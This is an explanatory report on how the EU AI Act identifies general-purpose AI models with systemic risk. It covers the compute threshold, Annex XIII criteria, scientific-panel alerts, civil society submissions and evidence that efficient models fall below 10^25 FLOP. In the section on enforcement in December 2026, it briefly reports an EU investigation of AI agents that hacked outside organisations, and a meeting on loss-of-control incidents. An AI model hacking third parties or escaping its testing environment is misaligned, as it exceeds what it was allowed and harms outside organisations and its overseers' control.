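# Civil society and AI safety groups on how the EU AI Act should identify systemic-risk models

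## How the AI Act decides which models pose systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Parliament and the Council of member states later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service.

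That chapter has two tiers. Every provider (roughly, a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market) must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test their models for large-scale dangers and reduce them. Whether a model falls in the upper tier depends heavily on how much computation was used to train it, and civil society groups have debated since 2023 whether a dangerous model trained with less computation would be left out. The Future of Life Institute, which runs a widely read website on the Act, describes itself as the world's oldest and largest nonprofit working for the responsible development of AI. The Future Society, a nonprofit active in Europe and the United States, works on AI governance.

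### Three definitions

Article 3 defines the key terms. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

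"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission issued guidelines in 2025 with a rule of thumb. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general enough if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A model above that figure may still not count if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model below it may count.

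The same article defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the level "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so it rises whenever a better model appears, without any change to the law. A model that met it in 2024 may now fall far short.

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. A harm that a chatbot without those capabilities could also cause therefore appears not to qualify, however common it is. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on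 the model to their customers.

### The capability test and the compute presumption

Article 51 turns these definitions into a rule. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model has systemic-risk status if it meets either of two conditions:

- (a) It has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".
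- (b) The Commission decides that its capabilities or its impact are equivalent to those in point (a), having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

Compute first appears in the next paragraph of the article. When the cumulative computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The regulator does not have to prove this, but the provider can contest it. Article 51 does not presume that a model trained with less compute, such as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, is safe or weak.

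A model can therefore enter the upper tier in three ways: it crosses the compute threshold, tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that it belongs there. The test route is the least developed, and the Commission's own FAQ hardly distinguishes it from the compute threshold. Yet the duty to notify the Commission applies to condition (a) as a whole, which covers both. Read literally, the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission if its model matches the most advanced models with only half the threshold compute. But the Act names no benchmark or passing score, so it is hard to see how such a provider would know that its model had met the condition, or how a regulator would show that the provider should have known.

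The Act's preamble explains why it uses compute. The passage, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" given the state of the art when the Act took effect. The count is cumulative and includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. Computation used to answer users afterwards falls outside that description.

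A common estimate of a language model's training compute multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens is under it, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

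The drafters expected the 10^25 figure to change. Recital 111 calls for adjusting it to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and for supplementing the compute count with benchmarks. Article 51 obliges the Commission to make such changes "when necessary", by delegated act. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission can adopt without reopening the AI Act. It takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can update the Annex XIII criteria in the same way. Groups and researchers who track the law disagree about whether 10^25 is still the right number.

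### Annex XIII and the 10,000 business users

Seven criteria guide a designation, the individual decision by which the Commission places a model in the upper tier. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the annex, has them in the order of the Act:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or estimated from cost, time or energy consumption
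- (d) the types of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, including specialised types such as biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach
- (g) the number of registered end users

Criteria (a) to (c) measure the scale of training. A model that reaches a given ability with much less compute than its predecessors will look unremarkable on most of them, so the case for designating it would have to rest on the criteria for modalities, test results and users. The annex permits this because it does not weight the criteria or require a model to meet a minimum number of them, and Recital 111 refers to an "overall assessment".

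Criterion (f) contains the only numerical threshold for users in the list, and some summaries of the Act misreport it. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market when its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Meeting this threshold satisfies only criterion (f) and does not by itself classify the model as posing systemic risk.

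Suppose a translation company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and signs up 12,000 European firms. Because the model has more than 10,000 business users, it is presumed to meet criterion (f) unless the company can show otherwise. The company doesn't have to notify anyone because of this, and it takes on the upper-tier duties only if the Commission weighs the other criteria and issues a decision designating the model. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, is presumed to meet the capability condition in Article 51 itself, so it is classified without a Commission decision. The Commission can also consider designating a model with far fewer than 10,000 business users if its capabilities warrant it.

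The AI Act is unclear on whether wide use alone could justify a designation. Article 51 refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and Recital 111 treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high capabilities. But the Article 3 definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

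### One model above the line

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the notification procedure in force since 27 July 2026. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers usually plan the compute for a run this large in advance, so the notification can be due well before there is a finished model to test.

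When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's FAQ, it may also argue that the model falls short of the most advanced models, which might help the developer of a large model that performs poorly. The company bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient substance.

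A model keeps its systemic-risk status while its provider contests it. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Providers can't count on avoiding the status by failing to notify the Commission, which can designate a model that it learns about by other means. The Future of Life Institute, in its guide to enforcement, considers it highly plausible that a failure to notify can itself lead to a fine.

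### One model below the line

A model might need only 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and still perform close to the best available, while its provider has filed nothing. In that case, the Commission can act on its own initiative, or the scientific panel can send a qualified alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert requires a majority vote and must give the provider's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its investigative powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide. Those powers include demanding documents and evaluating the model,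 if necessary through outside experts.

The Commission's legal basis for testing a model before designating it is less clear when it acts alone than when it acts on an alert. The guide describes two purposes for which the Commission may evaluate a model: to check a provider's compliance when the provider's information was insufficient, and to investigate the systemic risks of models that already have systemic-risk status. A model below the threshold usually lacks that status. After an alert, Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter".

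If the assessment under Annex XIII shows equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission may designate the model but is not required to, and Article 52 sets no deadline. The provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but need not reopen the case. If it reopens the case and confirms the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

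Providers have the same duties however their model is classified as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack. Open-source developers also lose their exemptions.

### The position in December 2026

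These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

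The European Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice", but it has begun to use its formal powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had sent information requests on cybersecurity, safety and copyright to selected, unnamed developers of the most advanced models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In that case, it is unresolved whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, but this question is separate from how the Act classifies models.

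The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the classification rules. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no change to Articles 51, 52 or 90, to Annex XIII, or to the three definitions above. It restates the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts on the threshold and the criteria. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

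The Commission does not appear to have published a record of designating any model below the compute threshold. Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but it does not seem to have done so yet. The alert route is very new, as the scientific panel first met only shortly before enforcement began. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents but mentions no qualified alert. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announces ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine under a separate law about online platforms, which does not classify the underlying model under the AI Act.

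## What the groups asked for, 2023 to 2025

In the summer of 2023, the Parliament and the Council had each adopted a version of the AI Act and were negotiating a common text with the Commission, a stage known as the trilogue. Neither version contained the 10^25 threshold. The Council's version treated general-purpose AI as a single class. The Parliament's singled out "foundation models", large models on which other companies build products, and gave their providers separate duties. The groups' first submissions therefore dealt with how many classes the law should have and how to distinguish them.

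### One category and no threshold

The Future of Life Institute sided with the Council. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) proposed in *FLI Position Paper* to define a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use for and adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks, including some its developers never designed it for. They considered the word "distinct" crucial because they expected it to limit the definition to the most disruptive systems. Their definition set no threshold for compute, size or number of users.

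The Parliament had defined foundation models partly by their training on "broad data at scale". Brakel and Uuk objected that developers might train a model in simulated environments, rely much less on large data sets, and still produce one that performs general functions. If the negotiators insisted on defining foundation models, Brakel and Uuk wanted a definition based on what the models can do. They did not discuss compute thresholds, but their reasoning also applies there, because a definition tied to one way of building capable models will miss those built another way.

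The paper argued against two classes because of the incentives they would create. Under the Parliament's approach, a model counted as a foundation model only if other companies could build on it. By the paper's assessment, GPT-4 qualified, but Anthropic's Claude, then available only as a stand-alone product, did not. A provider could therefore escape the heavier duties by temporarily barring smaller European firms from building on its model. This argument is strong against a line based on how a company sells its model. It is weaker against a line based on capability, which a company can't change by rewriting its contracts. A compute threshold is somewhere in between, since a developer can stop training just short of it.

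Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited outside auditors to test every general-purpose system for dangerous capabilities, potential use as a weapon and risks to society, and to certify it before release. Providers would also have had to check who their customers were and how they used the system. Because all general-purpose systems would have been in a single category, the capability tests would have decided only whether a system could go on sale.

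A cheaply trained model would have faced the same audit as GPT-4 if it could do enough distinct tasks. The drawback is that many weak models can also do enough tasks to face the audit. Brakel and Uuk assumed that providers were "the largest and most well-resourced companies in the world" and could absorb the cost. This reasonably described the market leaders in 2023, but a small firm with a modest chatbot would have faced the same cost.

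### Three tiers, with compute as a stand-in

Two months later came a proposal for graduated duties, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). It separated general-purpose AI models from the generative AI systems that companies build on top of them, and then divided the models in two:

- Generative AI systems, with more than 400 providers at the time, would have the fewest requirements.
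- Type-I general-purpose AI models, with about 14 providers, would have more.
- Type-II models, the cutting edge, with about 10 providers, would have to meet the full set.

Six companies had models in both upper tiers, so the two tiers together covered about 18 providers. The extra burden would have fallen on few companies, which was one argument for tiers.

The Future Society based the tiers on the generality of a model's capabilities, which in its view "predicts quite well" how risky the model is. The group said regulators could approximate generality by training compute, since developers already know that figure and can predict it because compute is a major part of their costs. It wanted the metric updated over time "until better metrics are available".

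So compute was an interim and indirect measure in this scheme. It was a proxy for generality, which was itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be wrong. A developer may get the same generality with less compute. A model may also be dangerous because it is very good at a few things, such as finding flaws in software, while a more versatile model is harmless.

By October 2023, the negotiators were considering their own tiers. That month, Google (2023) said that thresholds based on compute or the number of users were unsuitable.

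### How the proposals compare with the final law

The final Act is close to the Future of Life Institute's proposal in its basic definition and to The Future Society's in its structure. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The second phrase removes the incentive that worried Brakel and Uuk, since a provider can't leave the category by selling only a finished chatbot. The definition includes models trained on large amounts of data but doesn't require such training, so a model trained in another way can still qualify.

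The Act replaced the single class with two tiers, which divide the models much as The Future Society had separated Type-I from Type-II. It also uses compute in a similar way, as a presumption that the Commission can update. According to the European Commission's page on Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality", capabilities and systemic risk, and the AI Office should consult civil society and others about them.

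The Act is far from a complete match for the groups' proposals. The Future Society drew its dividing line by generality, whereas the Act measures the upper tier against the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no tier for generative systems. The Act also lets the Commission consider a model's reach, which was not part of the Future of Life Institute's definition.

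The three schemes would differ on a model that matched the best available with a tenth of the usual training compute. Under the Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal, it would face the full audit regardless of compute. Under The Future Society's, its generality would put it in the top tier, but a regulator relying on compute could place it too low until the metric changed. Under the Act, it would probably fall below the compute threshold for presuming systemic risk, so its classification would depend largely on whether the provider notified the Commission or the Commission found and designated the model itself.

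Other groups welcomed the compromise. *The EU AI Act*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote after the Council's final vote in May 2024, praised the compute threshold as pragmatic. The Centre conceded that the mechanism "may be imperfect" but called it "the best currently available". It noted that the EU's threshold was stricter than the 10^26 FLOP in the US executive order of the time. The Centre supported the threshold because it believed new capabilities had largely come from exponential growth in training compute, which had made progress reasonably predictable. For the same reason, it advised an understaffed AI Office to start with the models trained with the most compute.

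The Centre for Future Generations was worried about how the Act treats models already in the upper tier. Providers test their own models and report the results, and the Centre wanted mandatory outside evaluations before development and before release. In another report, it called for a third tier with a higher compute threshold, above which the law would presume "severe systemic risk". This would help with models much larger than those of 2024, but not with a dangerous model trained below the existing threshold. If progress came more from better methods than from larger training runs, the higher threshold would have the same weakness as the existing one.

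### How many experts it takes to raise an alarm

The scientific panel's qualified alert is one of the few ways a model below the threshold can come to the Commission's attention. In autumn 2024 the Commission consulted on draft rules for the panel, under which an alert needed a qualified majority, a higher bar than half of the members. The Future of Life Institute asked for a simple majority instead in its *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024).

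The main argument was that an alert does not classify a model. The AI Office still has to decide whether to act on it, and the Commission whether to designate the model. A mistaken alert can therefore be stopped later, while a warning that falls a few votes short may never reach the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute added that a higher voting threshold makes deadlock and long deliberation more likely in a fast-moving market, and that a precautionary approach suits a new technology.

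The European Commission's final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), require "at least a simple majority of the members". The regulation does not link the change to the Institute's submission. The Institute had argued that a simple majority was a low enough bar, while the Commission justified it in the preamble as a high enough one, because an alert can have serious implications for a provider.

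On a full panel of 60, an alert needs 31 votes, whereas a two-thirds rule would have required 40. The majority is counted from all members, not just those who vote, so not responding has the same effect as voting no. The panel may reduce this effect by including a "silence procedure" in its rules of procedure, which usually means that members who do not object count as agreeing.

Under the European Commission's regulation, panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but they are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests. To request documents from a provider, they need authorisation from a third of the members, and the AI Office can still refuse the request. A panel that suspects that an unfamiliar model poses systemic risk may therefore have to work unpaid and rely on public information.

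The Institute's other requests had mixed results:

| What the Future of Life Institute requested | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| A simple majority for qualified alerts | At least a simple majority of all members |
| An obligation to consult civil society, academia and industry when preparing alerts | Hearings with stakeholders, which the panel may hold if it wishes |
| Attendance lists, agendas, minutes and conclusions of hearings online within two weeks | Participation and conclusions online "without undue delay" |
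| Experts' declarations of interest online within two weeks | Declarations online "without undue delay" |
| Publication of alerts, without identifying the model or provider | No duty to publish alerts |
| A public summary of the AI Office's decision on each alert | No duty to publish the decision |

The request for outside consultation was directly relevant to classification. The Future of Life Institute argued that a wide range of views helps reveal interactions between models and risks that a narrow group of experts might miss. Mandatory consultation could slow the panel and so conflict with the Institute's request for faster alerts. Optional hearings avoid that delay, but they let the panel send an alert without consulting anyone outside it.

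The *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), from the human rights organisation Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), addressed some of the same issues but not the voting rule. ICCL wanted a deadline for the AI Office to answer the panel's requests, published reasons for granting or refusing them, and fewer references to trade secrets that might keep information from the experts. The final regulation gives the AI Office two weeks for each complete request or alert. It keeps the protection for trade secrets, and the AI Office reports its decisions on requests to the board of member states' representatives, not to the public.

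The regulation does not require anyone to publish alerts or the decisions on them, so the lack of any alert on the Commission's website is weak evidence that the panel has issued none. The AI Office could receive an alert about a model below the threshold and decide not to act on it without the public learning of either.

### What the AI Office asked in 2025

The AI Office addressed the compute count in spring 2025, when it prepared guidelines on the rules for general-purpose AI. The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines would not bind the courts but would show providers how the Commission intended to apply the law.

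The European Commission's working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, dealt mainly with which models fall into the lower tier. It proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images is a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. The AI Office called compute an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is, but considered it the best measure available for giving companies legal certainty. That is a narrower claim than the Centre for Future Generations made, because a metric can give companies legal certainty and still be a poor guide to what their models can do.

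The AI Office derived the figure from four models with roughly one billion to four billion parameters. One language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens came to 6 × 1.1 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^12, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The other three ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The models at the two ends of that range each had about one billion parameters, but the one at the top, an image model, took 40 times as much compute. The final guidelines set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP, ten times the draft threshold.

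The AI Office also considered using benchmarks to identify general-purpose models, the lower tier, but rejected them as "still too immature" to provide reliable criteria. But Article 51 relies on benchmarks and similar tools to identify high-impact capabilities in the upper tier. If benchmarks could not yet show whether a model was general, they probably could not show that a model matched the best in the world with enough certainty for a legal dispute.

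For the upper tier, the European Commission kept the 10^25 threshold and explained how to count towards it. Besides the activities that Recital 111 lists, providers would count the compute used to train any smaller models they had merged into the final one. They would leave out earlier experiments, small test runs and scaffolding, which is the software around a model that helps it plan, use tools or check its work when answering. A developer could therefore use scaffolding to make a model considerably more capable without adding to its count.

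The draft also covered companies that modify someone else's model. If a company added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The company would become the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk, as long as it knew or should have known the original figure. If the original model had used 4 × 10^24, the total would be only 6 × 10^24, and the company would normally have just the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model's provider, limited to its modification, even if it had given the model a dangerous new skill. The AI Office assumed at the time that no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk.

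Respondents answered an online survey, and many of its questions appear in *Consultation Response* (2025) by AFME, a European financial industry association. These included whether training compute was the best available metric "despite its various shortcomings", whether 10^22 FLOP was reasonable, how many models and companies it would cover, and whether compute was also the best way to measure a modification. AFME's reply includes no question about when the Commission should designate a model below the threshold, and designation was not among the seven topics in the working document. The final guidelines give further details on designation, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

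Industry bodies such as BSA (2025), which represents software companies, published their criticism of the compute metric. Several of the civil society groups most active on general-purpose AI appear not to have published replies to the survey: the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI (a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management), Pour Demain (a think tank) and the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research institute). The list of key documents in the Future of Life Institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* ends with the submission on the scientific panel, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the July 2023 paper. Any of these groups may have answered the survey without publishing the answer, so the lack of published replies doesn't show whether they agreed with the AI Office about compute.

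That spring, some of the groups were responding to drafts of the Code of Practice, which independent experts were writing to set out how providers could meet their duties under the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute commented on the third draft, and The Future Society published five recommendations for improving it. The Code mostly covers what providers must do once the law applies to them, but one dispute over the third draft concerned the meaning of systemic risk.

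### Whether systemic risk requires exceptional capabilities

The third draft moved fundamental rights risks, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to an appendix of risks that providers could choose to consider. In April 2025 a coalition of rights groups and researchers protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, in the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and 5Rights, which works on children's rights online.

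The signatories understood the drafters to be assuming that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities. Bias or abusive images would then fall outside the core list, because much weaker models can produce them too. The signatories called this reading "flawed" and pointed out that Article 51 also covers models with an equivalent impact. They cited a letter from the Act's parliamentary negotiators and the Council's former Spanish presidency, according to which systemic risks are significant because of their reach or their actual or foreseeable negative effects, and need no further test of severity.

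The signatories had support in Article 51 and the recitals, but their reading is in tension with the Article 3 definition, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. In the letter, they did not explain in detail how the provisions fit together. One could reconcile them by arguing that a top model's fluency and versatility make discrimination or image abuse worse on a large scale, so the risk is partly specific to its capabilities. That argument would bring these harms into the assessment of the most advanced models, but it would not clearly cover a weaker model that millions of people use.

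The request from the 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories concerned which risks providers must assess, not which models the Commission should classify. Their reading would still affect classification, because if reach and harm are enough to make a risk systemic, the Commission has a stronger case for designating a popular model of moderate ability, regardless of its training compute.

The disagreement did not divide safety groups neatly from rights groups. The Future Society, which in 2023 had wanted to rank models by the generality of their capabilities, signed the letter, as did Pour Demain and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Future Generations did not sign. But the Future of Life Institute had argued in its July 2023 paper that the Act should cover harms to "society as a whole", including to democracy and the rule of law. It gave discrimination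 and disinformation as examples of what general-purpose AI could make worse.

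## Whether a compute threshold misses dangerous efficient models

The concern about models trained with little compute is that dangerous ones will eventually fall below the threshold if it stays at 10^25 FLOP. The argument is that a model's danger depends on its capabilities, however much compute was used to train it, and that developers need less compute each year to reach any given level of capability. The claim about falling compute is the easiest to check, because some developers publish the necessary figures.

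### Two capable models below the threshold

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The factor is six because, for each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those.

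The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and built the reasoning model R1 on it a month later. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25. R1's additional training would have had to use twice as much compute as V3's to bring the total to the threshold. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. These estimates cover only the main training run, so the cumulative totals under the Act would be somewhat higher.

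In the spring of 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that DeepSeek had shown "that frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful estimate, which is that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell about sixfold each year. The paper uses results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. It then treats capability as k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is how much a model gains from more compute and b is how good the training methods are. Comparisons within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b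 rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9.

The estimate is very uncertain. Based on the Llama 2 family alone, the yearly factor is 4, and based on Llama 3.1 it is 20, a figure that Ho and colleagues themselves distrust. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no gain, to 50. For a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today, the difference is large:

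| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |

The table is based on the assumption that better methods help small and large training runs equally, but they may not. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little at small scale and much more at large scale. The savings may therefore shrink as the required compute falls, which would make the two-year figures too low.

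Leading developers benefit from better methods too, and they usually use the compute they save to train stronger models. A developer who stays just under the threshold will therefore trail them, and the same figures give a rough estimate of the gap. With equally good methods, a model trained with a tenth of the compute scores 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 points, lower. The best models have improved by about 0.55 points a year, so the gap is about eight months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the gap to a model of that size is about 14 months. Smaller developers rarely have methods as good as those of the leading companies, so many would be further behind.

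Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Outsiders had generally assumed they took more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the lower compute use. The disclosure weakens the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 defence of the threshold, which argued that growth in compute had driven most new capabilities.

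Anthropic's statement that "most" of the models used less than 10^26 does not show that a frontier Claude model fell below the EU's threshold, because 10^26 is ten times that threshold. Anthropic added that many of the models used "considerably less", as quoted in a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, but that could still mean 3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The largest models could also have used more than 10^26, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

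### Distillation, reinforcement learning and thinking time

Distillation is one of three techniques that weaken the link between a model's compute count and its capabilities. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Synthetic data counts towards the total, so the provider must include the compute the teacher used to generate the training text, but Recital 111 does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

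If the compute used to train a teacher model isn't counted, a student model can learn from it and still fall well below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so having that model write a trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, including that trillion, would take another 1.8 × 10^24. The total is about 2.6 × 10^24, roughly a quarter of the threshold, although the student has learned from a model well above it. Counting the teacher's own training would fix this, but it would also put every student of a large model above the threshold, however weak the student was.

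After its initial training on text, a model can be trained with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the initial stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were also almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than those three OpenAI models but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

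These figures undermine the Act less than they seem to, because reinforcement learning is meant to improve a model before deployment and its compute therefore belongs in the cumulative count. The comparison shows that capability can rise without better initial training, but not that it rose without more training compute overall. The threshold has a problem only if a unit of compute spent on reinforcement learning adds more capability than a unit spent on training on text.

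The Act does not count the computation a model uses when answering. Reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better the longer they work. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, and that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The extra computation costs money with each answer, which limits cheap misuse on a large scale but is much less of an obstacle to someone who needs one good answer to a dangerous question.

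OpenAI's small reasoning models are probably the best evidence that the threshold can miss a model close to the frontier. Judging by o4-mini's size, Epoch AI thinks it was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, o4-mini scores 2.47, compared with 2.51 for the much larger o3, which OpenAI released on the same day in April 2025, and 2.09 for GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's training compute, so the example depends on Epoch AI's judgement. Regulators were also already watching OpenAI, and an equally capable model from an unknown developer would be harder to notice.

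### Dangerous compared with what?

Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 to train a model that matches the best model of December 2025. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the company's model may not have them. If it does not, the threshold has not missed a systemic-risk model as the Act defines the term.

That is a good legal answer, but safety groups worry about harm, which does not depend on how a model ranks against others. If the best model of 2025 could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a cheaper equivalent can do so in 2026, and more companies can afford to train one. The extra year helps somewhat, because defenders have better models by then and have had time to study the risk. It probably helps more in computer security, where companies can fix the flaws an attacker would use, than in biology.

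How soon models below the EU's threshold become dangerous also depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities first require. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third. Repeating it would then still take 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. If training efficiency improved sixfold per year, a capability that first needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP would become reachable with 10^25 in just under two years. If these guesses are right, the Commission would have some time to adjust the rules, though not much by the standards of EU lawmaking.

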